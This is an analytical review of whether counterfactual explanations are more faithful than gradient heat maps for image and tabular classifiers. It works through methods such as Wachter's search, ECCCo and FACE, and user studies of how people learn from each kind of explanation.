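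A second classifier can catch other errors. If it doesn't assign the picture to the target class, the picture may be adversarial or may reveal a bias. If it detects a change of gender in a picture that should only have gained a smile, the user has reason to be suspicious. But the second classifier can't show whether the first relied on that change, and it may share the same biases if it was trained on similar data. A more direct test would be to undo the visible changes one at a time and run the original classifier after each. If the picture stays in the target class when the eyes return to their original shape, the change to the eyes was unnecessary. However, a partly restored face may again be unlike any picture in the classifier's training data.

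## Whether a counterfactual is more faithful than a gradient

The case for preferring a counterfactual to a gradient rests on a short argument:

1. A user who asks "why auklet and not cormorant?" wants to know what would make the classifier output cormorant.
2. A gradient is evidence only about pictures almost identical to the query image. If the decision boundary is far away, the classifier labels none of them cormorant.
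3. A counterfactual is a picture that the classifier does label cormorant, and anyone can confirm this by running the classifier on it.
4. So the counterfactual answers the user's question more faithfully.

A valid counterfactual gives one change that is enough to reach the target class, and a gradient doesn't. But users usually want to know more, such as which features mattered and whether another change would also have worked, and the argument that counterfactuals are more faithful is much weaker on those points.

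### What the user wants to know

Wachter and colleagues write that people affected by a decision may want an explanation that helps them understand the decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. Counterfactuals are best suited to the last of these aims. They concede that a counterfactual may not be enough for someone who needs to know how the system works. They also call counterfactuals and local approximations "generally incomparable", which leaves open the possibility that some questions call for a gradient.

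Wachter and colleagues draw on the theory of knowledge to justify calling a counterfactual an explanation. Suppose a man trusts a colleague because she is a Capricorn, and wouldn't trust her if she had a different star sign. On their account, her star sign explains his belief, even though it has nothing to do with how trustworthy she is. In the same way, a counterfactual can be faithful to a classifier that relies on absurd criteria, such as one that would have output "cormorant" if the sky had been greyer.

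White and Garcez (2019), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, follow the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that a good explanation states a general relation between causes and effects and so answers many what-if questions. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to Mr Jones, who earns $32,000. He would have got the loan with a salary of $35,000, or with $33,000 and more than five years in his job. Neither statement explains why the bank's model put his risk of default at 0.75, or shows whether years of employment matter only for people who earn less than $34,000. He could learn both from an equation that covered the region between him and the decision boundary.

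This is a fair complaint about a single counterfactual. It applies to a gradient as well, which describes the model at one point only.

### How well a local equation predicts the boundary

White and Garcez fit such an equation and measure how wrong it is about the decision boundary. For tabular data, their method works roughly like this:

1. Change one feature of the input in small steps until the classifier's decision changes, and record how far the feature moved. Repeat this for every feature.
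2. Generate 50,000 artificial cases, label them with the classifier, and keep about 200 that fill the space between the input and the nearest points just beyond the boundary. The classes should be about equally represented.
3. Fit a regression equation to these cases and force it to pass through the input.
4. Use the equation to predict how far each feature must move to change the decision. The error is the difference between this prediction and the recorded distance.

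In one of their examples, a neural network gave a woman a 0.72 probability of diabetes. Glucose has a coefficient of 0.23 in the fitted equation. Lowering the probability to 0.5 requires a drop of 0.22, so the equation predicts that glucose must fall by 0.22/0.23 = 0.96 on a standardised scale. The other two predictions also account for squared terms.

| Feature | Predicted change | Actual change |
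|---|---|---|
| Glucose | −0.96 | −1.32 |
| Body mass index | −1.38 | −1.54 |
| Age | −1.10 | −1.28 |

All three predicted changes are too small to reach the boundary, so the network would still classify the woman as diabetic after any one of them. The equation also wrongly implies that glucose, rather than age, needs the smallest change.

Across five case studies, White and Garcez report that their equations were on average over 40% more faithful by this measure than those of LIME, which gives most weight to cases close to the input. In a published LIME example that they examined, LIME's equation differed from the classifier's probability by more than 0.4 in about 20% of explanations. Their own equations became less accurate when fitted only to the cases nearest the input, which supports the claim that evidence from very close to the input is a poor guide to the boundary. A gradient uses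 the smallest possible neighbourhood, so it would probably do even worse, but White and Garcez tested regressions, not gradients.

They also consider inputs far from the boundary, where a neighbourhood that reaches the other class may no longer seem local. They reply that a question about another class requires a neighbourhood that reaches that class. That seems right, but a wide neighbourhood does not guarantee a good fit, as Wachter and colleagues' one-variable curve showed.

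The test has two limitations. One version of the method adds the actual crossing points to the regression data, so for that version the test partly measures how well the equation matches points used to fit it. The test also assumes that an explanation should locate the boundary, which a counterfactual found by the search in step 1 does without error by definition. The test can therefore show how badly a local equation locates the boundary, but not that an explanation should do so.

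### Valid counterfactuals with unnecessary changes

Invisible noise is often enough to make a counterfactual valid, and validity doesn't show whether every change was needed. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) reports exact checks of whether each change was needed, for small models.

They explained 3,755 predictions from 21 tabular datasets for each of two kinds of model: tree ensembles (sets of decision trees whose outputs are added up) and small neural networks. For each valid counterfactual, a solver looked for a set of its feature values that guarantees the new class whatever values the other features take, with no value that could be removed without losing that guarantee. A changed feature outside this set can go back to its original value without affecting the class.

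| Method | Tree ensembles: counterfactuals with unnecessary changes | Neural networks: counterfactuals with unnecessary changes |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter's search | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| DiCE | 22.6% | 9.2% |
| Growing Spheres | 0.7% | 6.1% |

Where counterfactuals from Wachter's search contained unnecessary changes, about half of the changed features were unnecessary for tree ensembles and about a fifth for networks. The implementation demanded a target probability of 1, which may have pushed the search further than necessary. The counterfactuals were all valid, but a user who took every changed feature as a reason for the decision would still often have been wrong.

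### All the closest counterfactuals at once

A feature that a counterfactual leaves unchanged can still matter to the decision. Wachter and colleagues discuss an early expert system that recommends a tax cut because inflation is high and there is a trade deficit. Either lower inflation or the absence of a deficit would have changed the recommendation. A user who sees only the counterfactual about inflation doesn't learn that the deficit also mattered.

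Ignatiev and colleagues address this by including every closest counterfactual, which is also nearer to Lewis's account of conditionals. They measure distance by the number of features that change. In their example, each of three features is 0 or 1, and the classifier outputs class 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, or if x₃ is 1. The input (1, 0, 0) belongs to class 0, and there are three ways to change one feature:

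- (0, 0, 0) stays in class 0.
- (1, 1, 0) moves to class 1.
- (1, 0, 1) moves to class 1.

The full explanation is therefore "x₂ or x₃", meaning that if either had been 1 and as little else as possible had changed, the output would have been class 1. A single counterfactual would have included only one of them.

Even the full set of closest counterfactuals can leave out features that matter. If the input to the same classifier is (0, 0, 0), changing x₃ alone changes the output, so the only closest counterfactual is (0, 0, 1) and the explanation includes only x₃. Setting both x₁ and x₂ to 1 would also change the output, but the definition excludes this counterfactual because it requires two changes.

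When the target class is further away, a counterfactual can identify features that matter only in combination. For example, a classifier might output class 1 only if x₁ and x₂ are both 1. At (0, 0), a method that tests one small change at a time finds no effect, much like a gradient in a flat region. The closest counterfactual is (1, 1), which correctly involves both features.

Finding every closest counterfactual takes a lot of computation. Ignatiev and colleagues tried it on the tree ensembles with a limit of 300 seconds per prediction, and 428 of the 3,755 runs didn't finish. The completed runs found a median of 19 closest counterfactuals, but the number ranged from 1 to 17,697, and a user could hardly read thousands of them. The datasets had at most 60 features, and the search was possible only because a tree ensemble divides each feature into a limited number of intervals. Ignatiev and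 colleagues didn't run this search on the neural networks because a network with continuous inputs can have infinitely many closest counterfactuals.

They also propose an explanation that takes less computation. It lists one set of changes and the other features that must stay the same. For the input (1, 0, 0), one such explanation is that setting x₂ to 1 and keeping x₁ at 1 leads to class 1, whatever x₃ is. The solver first finds a set of changes that are all necessary, then tests which of the remaining features can vary freely. All 3,755 runs finished for both kinds of model. The median time was 0.5 seconds for tree ensembles and 0.08 seconds for networks, and the median number of changed features was 1 for both.

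This guarantee is stronger than a check of one point because it covers a whole region. The region's size depends on the model. For tree ensembles, an average of 58.3% of the features could take any value. For the networks, the average was 17.4%, and 21.8% of the explanations covered only the counterfactual itself. The largest of these networks had 1,121 parameters, so the timings don't show how long the method would take on an image classifier with millions of parameters.

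### Faithful to what the model has learned

*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that very different counterfactuals can all be valid. The researchers trained a simple network on handwritten digits and used three methods to turn a 9 into a 7. Wachter's search returned an image almost identical to the original. A second method, which aims for confident predictions, returned an image that looked adversarial. A third, REVISE, searched a generator's latent space and returned a believable 7. The network gave all three images a very high probability of being a 7.

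Altmeyer and colleagues define plausibility and faithfulness in parallel. A plausible counterfactual resembles real examples of the target class, and a faithful one resembles what the model has learned about that class. To find out what the model has learned, they start from random inputs and repeatedly move them up the gradient of the target's logit z_t, with some random noise r at every step:

x ← x + (ε²/2) ∇z_t(x) + εr

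After many steps, sampling produces inputs with a high target logit much more often than others. A counterfactual's unfaithfulness is its average distance from a set of these samples, and its implausibility is its average distance from real examples of the target class.

Their method, ECCCo, adds two penalties to Wachter's objective. The first favours inputs with a high logit for the target class, and the second penalises inputs for which several classes remain credible, judged by the model's errors on held-out data. ECCCo+ also restricts the search to the main directions in which the data vary.

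The table lists unfaithfulness first and implausibility second, and lower is better for both. A joint energy model is a classifier that has also learned to generate realistic inputs.

| Method | House prices, ordinary networks | House prices, joint energy models | Digits, simple network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter's search | 4.04, 1.13 | 1.71, 0.99 | 0.247, 0.344 |
| REVISE | 3.96, 0.58 | 1.39, 0.59 | 0.248, 0.301 |
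| ECCCo | 3.69, 1.94 | 1.40, 0.69 | 0.243, 0.420 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88, 1.20 | 1.28, 0.60 | 0.246, 0.306 |

For the ordinary networks, the most faithful counterfactuals are also the least plausible, but faithfulness and plausibility go together for the joint energy models, where REVISE is about as faithful as ECCCo. Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that a method should produce plausible counterfactuals only when the model has learned something plausible. REVISE's counterfactuals look plausible for both kinds of model, so a user who sees them has less reason to suspect the worse model.

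On digits, ECCCo's unfaithfulness is less than 2% below that of Wachter's search, while its implausibility is 22% higher. The comparison also favors ECCCo, because ECCCo rewards a high target logit and the samples that define faithfulness also have a high target logit.

The definition has a deeper problem when applied to ordinary classifiers. In the earlier example with the gap u + 20v, real examples of the target class lie at (10, 0). Suppose both numbers must stay between −10 and 10, the target's logit is u + 20v and the other logit is 0. The samples then gather near (10, 10) because v has a large weight. A counterfactual there would be faithful but implausible, and it would show the dependence on v that a generator trained on the data would miss. The definition therefore works well with these logits.

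But the target's logit could also be 0 and the other logit −(u + 20v). The gap is the same, so the classifier gives every input the same probabilities as before. The target's logit is now constant, though, so the samples spread evenly over the whole square. The two versions therefore have different "faithful" counterfactuals despite having identical probabilities. Ordinary training rewards only correct probabilities, so it doesn't determine which version a network learns. A joint energy model learns this distinction from the data, so the measure makes more sense there.

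The samples also depend only on the target class, not on the query image. A perfect score means that the counterfactual looks like what the model has learned to classify as a cormorant, which only partly explains why it doesn't classify this particular bird as one. Altmeyer and colleagues found that counterfactuals closer to the original tended to be less faithful and less plausible. Someone who wants the smallest sufficient change would therefore choose a counterfactual that scores lower on this measure. The measure also can't be used to compare counterfactuals with gradients, because a heat map is not an input.

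### What a path adds to an endpoint

Some methods provide both a counterfactual and a path to it. These paths are of three kinds, and each kind is evidence about something different.

The simplest path to a counterfactual is the series of inputs that an optimiser passes through during the search. This path depends on the starting point, the step size and the penalties, so a different optimiser can take a different path through the same classifier. We can run the classifier at any point along the path, but we have no reason to think that the order of the changes means anything.

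A sequence of generated images, such as Mirror-CFE's animation, shows more about the order of the changes, but the decoder may add details that the classifier doesn't use.

The third kind is a route that passes through real data, or at least ends in it. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) uses such routes to test whether a counterfactual is connected to the classifier's training data. A counterfactual is justified, in the paper's terms, if a continuous path leads from it to a correctly classified training example of the same class and the classifier predicts that class all along the path. The path doesn't have to start at the query. In one example, a small random forest was 98% accurate on two crescent-shaped classes, but a counterfactual could still be unjustified if it fell in a pocket inside the blue region that the forest classified as red,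 because the pocket contained no red training examples.

To look for such pockets, they draw a ball around the input, extending it to the nearest correctly classified example of another class. They fill the ball with random points, keep those that the classifier assigns to the other class, and link points that are close together. If a cluster has no link to a training example, they extend the search outwards before counting the cluster as unjustified.

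The last column of the table gives the share of counterfactuals from Growing Spheres that were justified. It covers only risky inputs, for which at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified.

| Data and classifier | Inputs with unjustified counterfactuals nearby | Average share unjustified | Growing Spheres, justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescents, random forest | 37% | 7.0% | 67% |
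| Boston housing, random forest | 63% | 16.0% | 84% |
| Boston housing, support vector classifier | 29% | 6.1% | 93% |
| Recidivism, random forest | 81% | 26.6% | 94% |

A random choice among the counterfactuals near a risky input would be justified at most 75% of the time. Growing Spheres did much better than that on the recidivism data but no better on the crescents. LORE, which tries to change few features, gave justified counterfactuals in 83% of risky cases on the crescents and in 98% to 100% on the other three rows. Laugel and colleagues suggest that inputs far from the boundary are at greater risk because the ball around them is larger. They didn't test this prediction, but it is the most relevant one here.

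An unjustified counterfactual may still be faithful to the classifier, because the red pocket is part of the classifier. A developer would want to know about the pocket, but a doctor who wants to learn from a diagnosis has less use for it because no known case supports it. Laugel and colleagues concluded that there was no satisfactory way to make explanations faithful to both the classifier and the data.

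Justification also doesn't rule out adversarial perturbations. In the example with the gap u + 20v, a straight line from the adversarial counterfactual to a real example at (10, 0) never leaves the target class, so the counterfactual is justified. Laugel and colleagues mention early experiments in which adversarial examples met their definition of a justified counterfactual. Their procedure is meant for data with few features, since random points can't fill a 150,528-dimensional ball.

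Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, require a route from the query to the counterfactual. They are mainly concerned with advice, and give the example of a low-skilled mortgage applicant who hears that he should double his salary, which may be hard unless he first gains new skills. Their method builds a network of links between training examples and looks for the cheapest route:

1. Link every pair of examples that are close enough together, and remove links that represent impossible changes, such as becoming younger.
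2. Give each link a cost, equal to its length times −log p, where p is the estimated density of the data at the midpoint.
3. Find the examples that the classifier assigns to the target class with enough confidence and that lie in a dense enough region.
4. Return the one with the lowest total cost from the query.

For example, two links of length 1 through regions with a density of 0.5 have a weight of 0.69 each, or 1.39 in total. A single link of length 1.5 through a region with a density of 0.1 has a weight of 3.45. The longer route has the lower total weight because it passes through regions where more people are found.

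The published evidence for FACE consists of pictures, with no faithfulness scores or comparison with gradients. On a two-dimensional dataset, strict settings gave no counterfactual, looser settings gave a good one, and even looser settings gave a bad one. On handwritten digits, Poyiadzi and colleagues show two routes that pass through a series of zeros and end at an eight.

Later work has pointed out that the density at the midpoint of a long link may be high even if the rest of the link crosses an empty region. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) therefore considers the density along the whole link, either by requiring every point to exceed a threshold or by using the average. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) also adds up the cost continuously along the path. *Personalized Algorithmic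 Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) notes that FACE supplies examples, not a sequence of actions, and that one implementation needs memory proportional to the square of the number of examples. For 60,000 digits, that is 3.6 billion entries.

FACE's counterfactual is a real training example, so it can't be a picture with invisible noise added. But the classifier has little influence on the route. It determines which examples can serve as the endpoint, while the data determine the links and their weights. Two classifiers that accept the same endpoints produce the same route, even if they rely on different features. In the digit examples, the only informative step is the last one, from a zero to an eight, and those two pictures may differ in many ways that the classifier ignores. So the route is useful evidence that a change is achievable, but it provides very little evidence of why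 the classifier decided as it did.

### Tests with a planted cue

A more direct test is to train a network on data with a planted cue, so that the experimenter knows what it relies on, and see which explanation finds the cue. Shah and colleagues did this for gradients with their two-block digits. Rodríguez and colleagues did it for counterfactuals with a smile classifier trained on smiling men and unsmiling women. The two studies used different networks and cues, so their results don't show which kind of explanation would do better on the same network.

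For a question about a distant target class, the cue should be something the target class has and the query image lacks. Suppose every cormorant photograph in the training data has a yellow square of four pixels in one corner. One unit in the network adds up how yellow the four pixels are, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The unit outputs the amount by which this sum exceeds 3, or zero if it doesn't, and the network adds ten times this output to the cormorant's logit. An auklet photograph without the square has a sum of 0 and a gap of −5.

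The gradient of the gap with respect to the four pixels is zero because a slight increase in yellow doesn't activate the unit, so a heat map at the query image misses the cue. A gradient-based counterfactual search starting at the query image also gets no signal from these pixels, so it is likely to change something else. Copying the corner from a cormorant photograph raises the sum to 4 and the gap to +5, so an exhaustive search over region swaps would find the square. Integrated gradients with the cormorant photograph as the baseline would also find it, because the straight line between the two photographs passes through the range where the unit is active.

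In this example, a method's faithfulness depends on whether it tests a large enough change in the right place. Only some counterfactual methods and some gradient-based methods do this, so a planted-cue test that compared one method of each kind would be weak evidence about counterfactuals and gradients in general.

The scoring also has to allow for other ways to reach the target class. If the network is vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, the nearest counterfactual may change the class by adding noise elsewhere in the image and leave the corner unchanged. A test that counts only the yellow square would mark this as a failure, although the network does respond to the noise. The experimenter can check that the network relies on the square by removing it from cormorant photographs and measuring the loss of accuracy, but that doesn't prove the network relies on nothing else. It would be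 fairer to count how often each method finds the square, and then test separately whether the other features the method marks can change the network's decision.

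## What people learn from counterfactuals and from heat maps

Tests with a planted cue compare an explanation with what the network relies on. Most user studies instead measure whether people get better at a task, such as recognising birds, after seeing explanations. A field guide with arrows pointing to the right feathers would probably teach people more about birds than any explanation of a network, even though it contains no information about the network.

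### Teaching people to tell two species apart

Goyal and colleagues used their region swaps to teach people to tell bird species apart. In each session, a participant learned two species from nine training photographs, labelling each photograph "Alpha" or "Bravo" with an example of each species on the screen. In one version, participants who chose wrongly were told only that they were wrong. In the second, they also saw the region that Grad-CAM marked as most important for the predicted species. In the third, they saw a counterfactual explanation, which paired a region of the bird with a region of a similarly posed bird of the other species. All participants then classified five test photographs from memory, without feedback.

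The participants, 26 graduate students in machine learning, completed an average of 6.2 sessions each. Their test accuracy was 78.77% with counterfactuals, 74.29% with Grad-CAM and 71.09% with neither.

Goyal and colleagues report the advantage of counterfactual explanations over no explanation at a confidence level of 87%, and the advantage over Grad-CAM at 51%. Researchers usually require 95%. A level of 51% means that if the two kinds of feedback taught equally well, chance would produce a gap this large about half the time. The Grad-CAM result is compatible with a real advantage of several points, no advantage, or a small disadvantage. Goyal and colleagues call for further study.

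The result also doesn't show that Grad-CAM is just as good, because the study was too small to detect a gap of 4.5 points. It produced about 800 test answers in total. An 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual significance level would have required about 1,400 answers for each kind of feedback, even if all the answers were independent. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, say that the design required more than 100 participants.

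The design also gave the explanations little chance to help. Participants saw an explanation only after a mistake, so even someone who guessed every time would have seen four or five per session. And the counterfactual showed two matched regions while Grad-CAM marked one, so a clear advantage for the counterfactual could have come from the side-by-side comparison rather than from how the method chose the regions.

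In a smaller follow-up, nine people with no knowledge of machine learning scored 61.7% without explanations and 72.4% with counterfactuals. Goyal and colleagues report no Grad-CAM result for this group.

All these scores measure how often people named the correct species, not how often they predicted the network's answer. If the network relied on the background, participants could therefore have scored poorly after seeing an explanation that faithfully marked it.

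### Darkening the rest of the picture

Wang and Vasconcelos describe Goyal's counterfactual feedback as "much more effective" than telling people whether they were right, but a confidence level of 87% doesn't support so strong a claim. They changed the experiment for their own method, SCOUT, because learners who see a box on a photograph can still pick up clues outside it. They darkened everything except the highlighted regions and told learners not to be distracted by the dark parts. They also chose a harder pair of birds, *Setophaga citrina* and the Kentucky Warbler, which learners can't tell apart by colour alone.

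Learners first tried to classify 20 photographs and could answer "Don't know", which all of them did. They then studied ten pairs of birds with explanations and took a test of 20 two-choice questions. One control condition highlighted random regions without telling the learners that they were random, and another highlighted the whole picture.

| What learners saw during training | Test accuracy |
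|---|---|
| SCOUT's regions | 95% |
| The whole picture | 77% |
| Random regions | 60% |

The comparison with the whole picture is the most informative because those learners could see everything that SCOUT's learners saw and more, yet they learned less. Directing attention to certain parts evidently helped. Learners shown random regions did worse than those shown the whole picture, probably because the darkening hid useful features. The benefit of highlighting therefore probably depends on what is highlighted.

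The experiment has no Grad-CAM condition. If the two warblers differ mainly around the head, an ordinary heat map covering the head might have taught people just as well. All three figures also come from one pair of species, and Wang and Vasconcelos don't report how many people took part.

SCOUT itself relies on gradient-based heat maps, so the 95% also doesn't show that counterfactuals work better than gradients. It suggests that people can learn well from heat maps that take the other class into account and appear next to an example of it.

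### How people correct a misclassified image

Delaney and colleagues asked people to make their own counterfactuals. They trained one network on handwritten digits and another on doodles of five kinds of object, then selected 50 digits and 30 doodles that the networks had misclassified. Participants saw, for example, a 5 that the network had labelled as a 3, and edited it with a pen and an eraser to help the network label it correctly. Forty-two computer science students corrected the digits, and another five corrected the doodles in a pilot study. The researchers told half of the first group to make the smallest changes needed.

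The study applied four search methods to the same images: Wachter's search, CEM, REVISE and VLK. VLK also penalises distance from the original but pulls the result towards typical examples of the target class.

People changed the digits significantly more than Wachter's search, CEM and VLK did. People told to make the smallest changes made smaller ones, but these were still larger than those three methods' changes. Only REVISE, which searches a generator's latent space, changed the digits about as much as people. When one network mistook a helicopter for a mushroom, people added rotor blades. REVISE found no counterfactual, and the other search methods changed a few pixels imperceptibly.

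Delaney and colleagues also measured how typical the counterfactuals were of the target class. The "confidence" columns below show the network's average confidence in that class with randomly chosen units switched off. To measure "training value", they trained a simple classifier on only the counterfactuals and compared its accuracy with that of one trained on well-chosen typical images.

| Source of the counterfactuals | Confidence, digits | Confidence, doodles | Training value, digits | Training value, doodles |
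|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter's search | 0.62 | 0.34 | 42.7% | 41.3% |
| CEM | 0.59 | 0.19 | 43.2% | 41.5% |
| VLK | 0.66 | 0.31 | 49.3% | 45.9% |
| REVISE | 0.33 | 0.16 | 45.8% | 49.4% |
| People | 0.94 | 0.71 | 50.1% | 56.0% |

People's versions rank first in every column, and the network's gradients also indicated that they were the most similar to typical members of the target class. The lead is less impressive than it looks, because a search for the smallest change aims to stop near the decision boundary and so should produce low confidence. People also barely beat VLK on training value for digits, and both VLK and REVISE beat people on a measure of how well each image fits in with its nearest neighbours in the data.

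Delaney and colleagues averaged everyone's edits to get one human answer per image. An average can't be farther from the original than the individual edits are on average, so averaging can't have exaggerated the finding that people make large changes. But averaging keeps the strokes that most people drew and fades the unusual ones, which may make the result look more typical than any one person's drawing.

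Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer counterfactuals close to typical examples. Their participants drew counterfactuals but never chose between them, and nobody tested whether the drawings helped anyone understand the network. The participants also couldn't see how the network responded to their edits, so anyone who wanted to be sure of crossing the decision boundary had good reason to draw an unmistakable 5.

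The drawings are good evidence of what people think a 5 should look like, but they can't show which changes would make this network classify an image as a 5, because people would have drawn much the same 5 for any network that made the same mistake. The images also all belonged to the class that people edited them towards. People might edit differently when the image belongs to another class, such as when they turn an auklet into a cormorant.

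### Closest against plausible counterfactuals

In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) found that people learned less from realistic counterfactuals. The researchers had expected realistic ones to help, as we might too if the counterfactuals people produce themselves are typical of the target class.

In an online game by Kuhl and colleagues, participants ran a zoo for aliens. In each of 12 rounds, they fed their pack of aliens up to six leaves from each of five plants, and a decision tree calculated how much the pack grew or shrank. After every second round, they saw which meals would have worked better. One group received the closest counterfactuals, which changed their meals as little as possible. The other received "plausible" ones, which had to be meals from the tree's training data. The analysis covered 74 of the 100 participants,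 after excluding people who rushed or failed attention checks.

The group with the closest counterfactuals had larger packs by the end, but the effect was modest. The difference was not significant over the whole game, only in the last two rounds. The result for round 11 is doubtful because its p-value of 0.012 doesn't seem to be corrected for testing 12 rounds. The result for round 12 is stronger.

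The rule behind the data suggests why the closest counterfactuals might help. More of plant 2 made the pack grow, but only if the meal also had one or two leaves of plant 4, or at least four of plant 5. If a player serves plenty of plant 2 and no plant 4 or 5, adding one leaf of plant 4 is enough to make the pack grow, and a counterfactual that changes nothing else shows this clearly. If the training data don't contain that meal, the plausible counterfactual may also change plants 1 and 3, which have no effect, and the player can't tell which change mattered. Kuhl and colleagues offer similar explanations, including the extra mental effort of comparing two very different meals, but they didn't test them.

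The result is evidence against treating plausibility as a goal in itself. Restricting counterfactuals to realistic inputs can add changes that aren't needed to change the model's prediction, and people then have to work out which ones to ignore.

But the game doesn't test the main reason for wanting plausible images, which is to make the change visible. The closest counterfactual to a photograph often differs from it by a pattern that nobody can see, and people can't learn from that. In the game, players could read every change as a number of leaves. An "implausible" meal was just a combination missing from the training data, which lacked at least two-thirds of the combinations in the full dataset, and it was no stranger than any other meal a player could serve. The game's results suggest that it's best to make the change visible and keep the rest of the image as it was, although this still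 needs testing with images.

The more successful players also didn't have better explicit knowledge of the model, even though the decision tree determined the outcome of every meal. After the game, participants said which plants had mattered. The more successful group, which saw the closest counterfactuals, judged an average of 2.85 of the five plants correctly, compared with 3.21 for the other group and 2.5 expected from guessing. The difference between the groups was not significant. Both groups rated their explanations as equally useful, so these ratings alone would not have revealed the difference in performance.

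### Predicting the classifier

A better test of whether people understand a model is to ask them to predict its output for a new input. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) used this test with a classifier that had learned to tell huskies from wolves from a biased set of photographs. The 242 participants couldn't succeed by knowing about huskies and wolves, because the classifier used something else. In a control, people saw maps of whatever stands out visually, computed without the classifier. They predicted the classifier's output less accurately with these maps than with no explanation, much as random regions taught people less about warblers than the whole picture did.

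Berthouze (2020) reports that heat maps computed from a network helped people learn some of the image features the network was sensitive to, but gave them very limited help in predicting its output for new images.

Delaney and colleagues discuss a study by Akula and others that compared counterfactual methods, including Goyal's, with heat maps such as Grad-CAM. The study measured how well people's answers agreed with the model's predictions, and a new counterfactual method called CoCoX scored highest. But one of its two experiments divided 20 experts among ten conditions, with five test images each, so the CoCoX result in that experiment is based on ten answers from two people.

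Recent studies have done little to settle the comparison for images. In *Explaining in Diffusion*, Kazimi (2025) showed participants an original photograph, an edited counterfactual and a Grad-CAM map. In one example, the edit changed a bird's beak, while Grad-CAM marked both the beak and the wing. The map therefore shows less precisely what the edit changed, but the classifier may have used the wing. This comparison favours the edit, because the edit shows the changed attribute directly.

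*Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion* (Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues, 2025) reports that generated counterfactuals taught people to distinguish similar categories better than traditional approaches did. The system is designed to reveal differences between categories, so its success is evidence about teaching, not about whether an explanation is faithful. In *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), 24 participants could edit a bird's attributes and watch the explanation change, but the explanations were mock-ups, so they couldn't reveal anything about a real model. In medicine, *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) leaves for future work whether clinicians find such images useful for checking models.

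Existing studies already provide most of what a good comparison would need. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* used synthetic images for which the experimenters knew how much each attribute mattered to the model, and tested whether 240 participants could identify the relevant ones. Participants did better when they looked at various images alongside the model's predictions than when they were given concept-based explanations, so any new method should have to beat that baseline. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varied how much a heat map overlapped with the part of a time series that a simulated AI used, from 100% down to 55%, and measured how well people predicted the AI's answers. The same design could include counterfactuals, with target classes near to and far from the input.

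*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) used tables of features instead of images to compare no explanation, feature importance scores, ordinary counterfactuals with a single value for each feature, and counterfactuals that give a range of values. Only the ranges significantly improved both understanding of the model and trust in it, compared with no explanation. This fits White and Garcez's complaint that a single counterfactual gives too little information about the model's behaviour elsewhere. If a bank tells an applicant that £45,000 would have been enough, she still doesn't know whether £50,000 would be, but she could learn that from a range.
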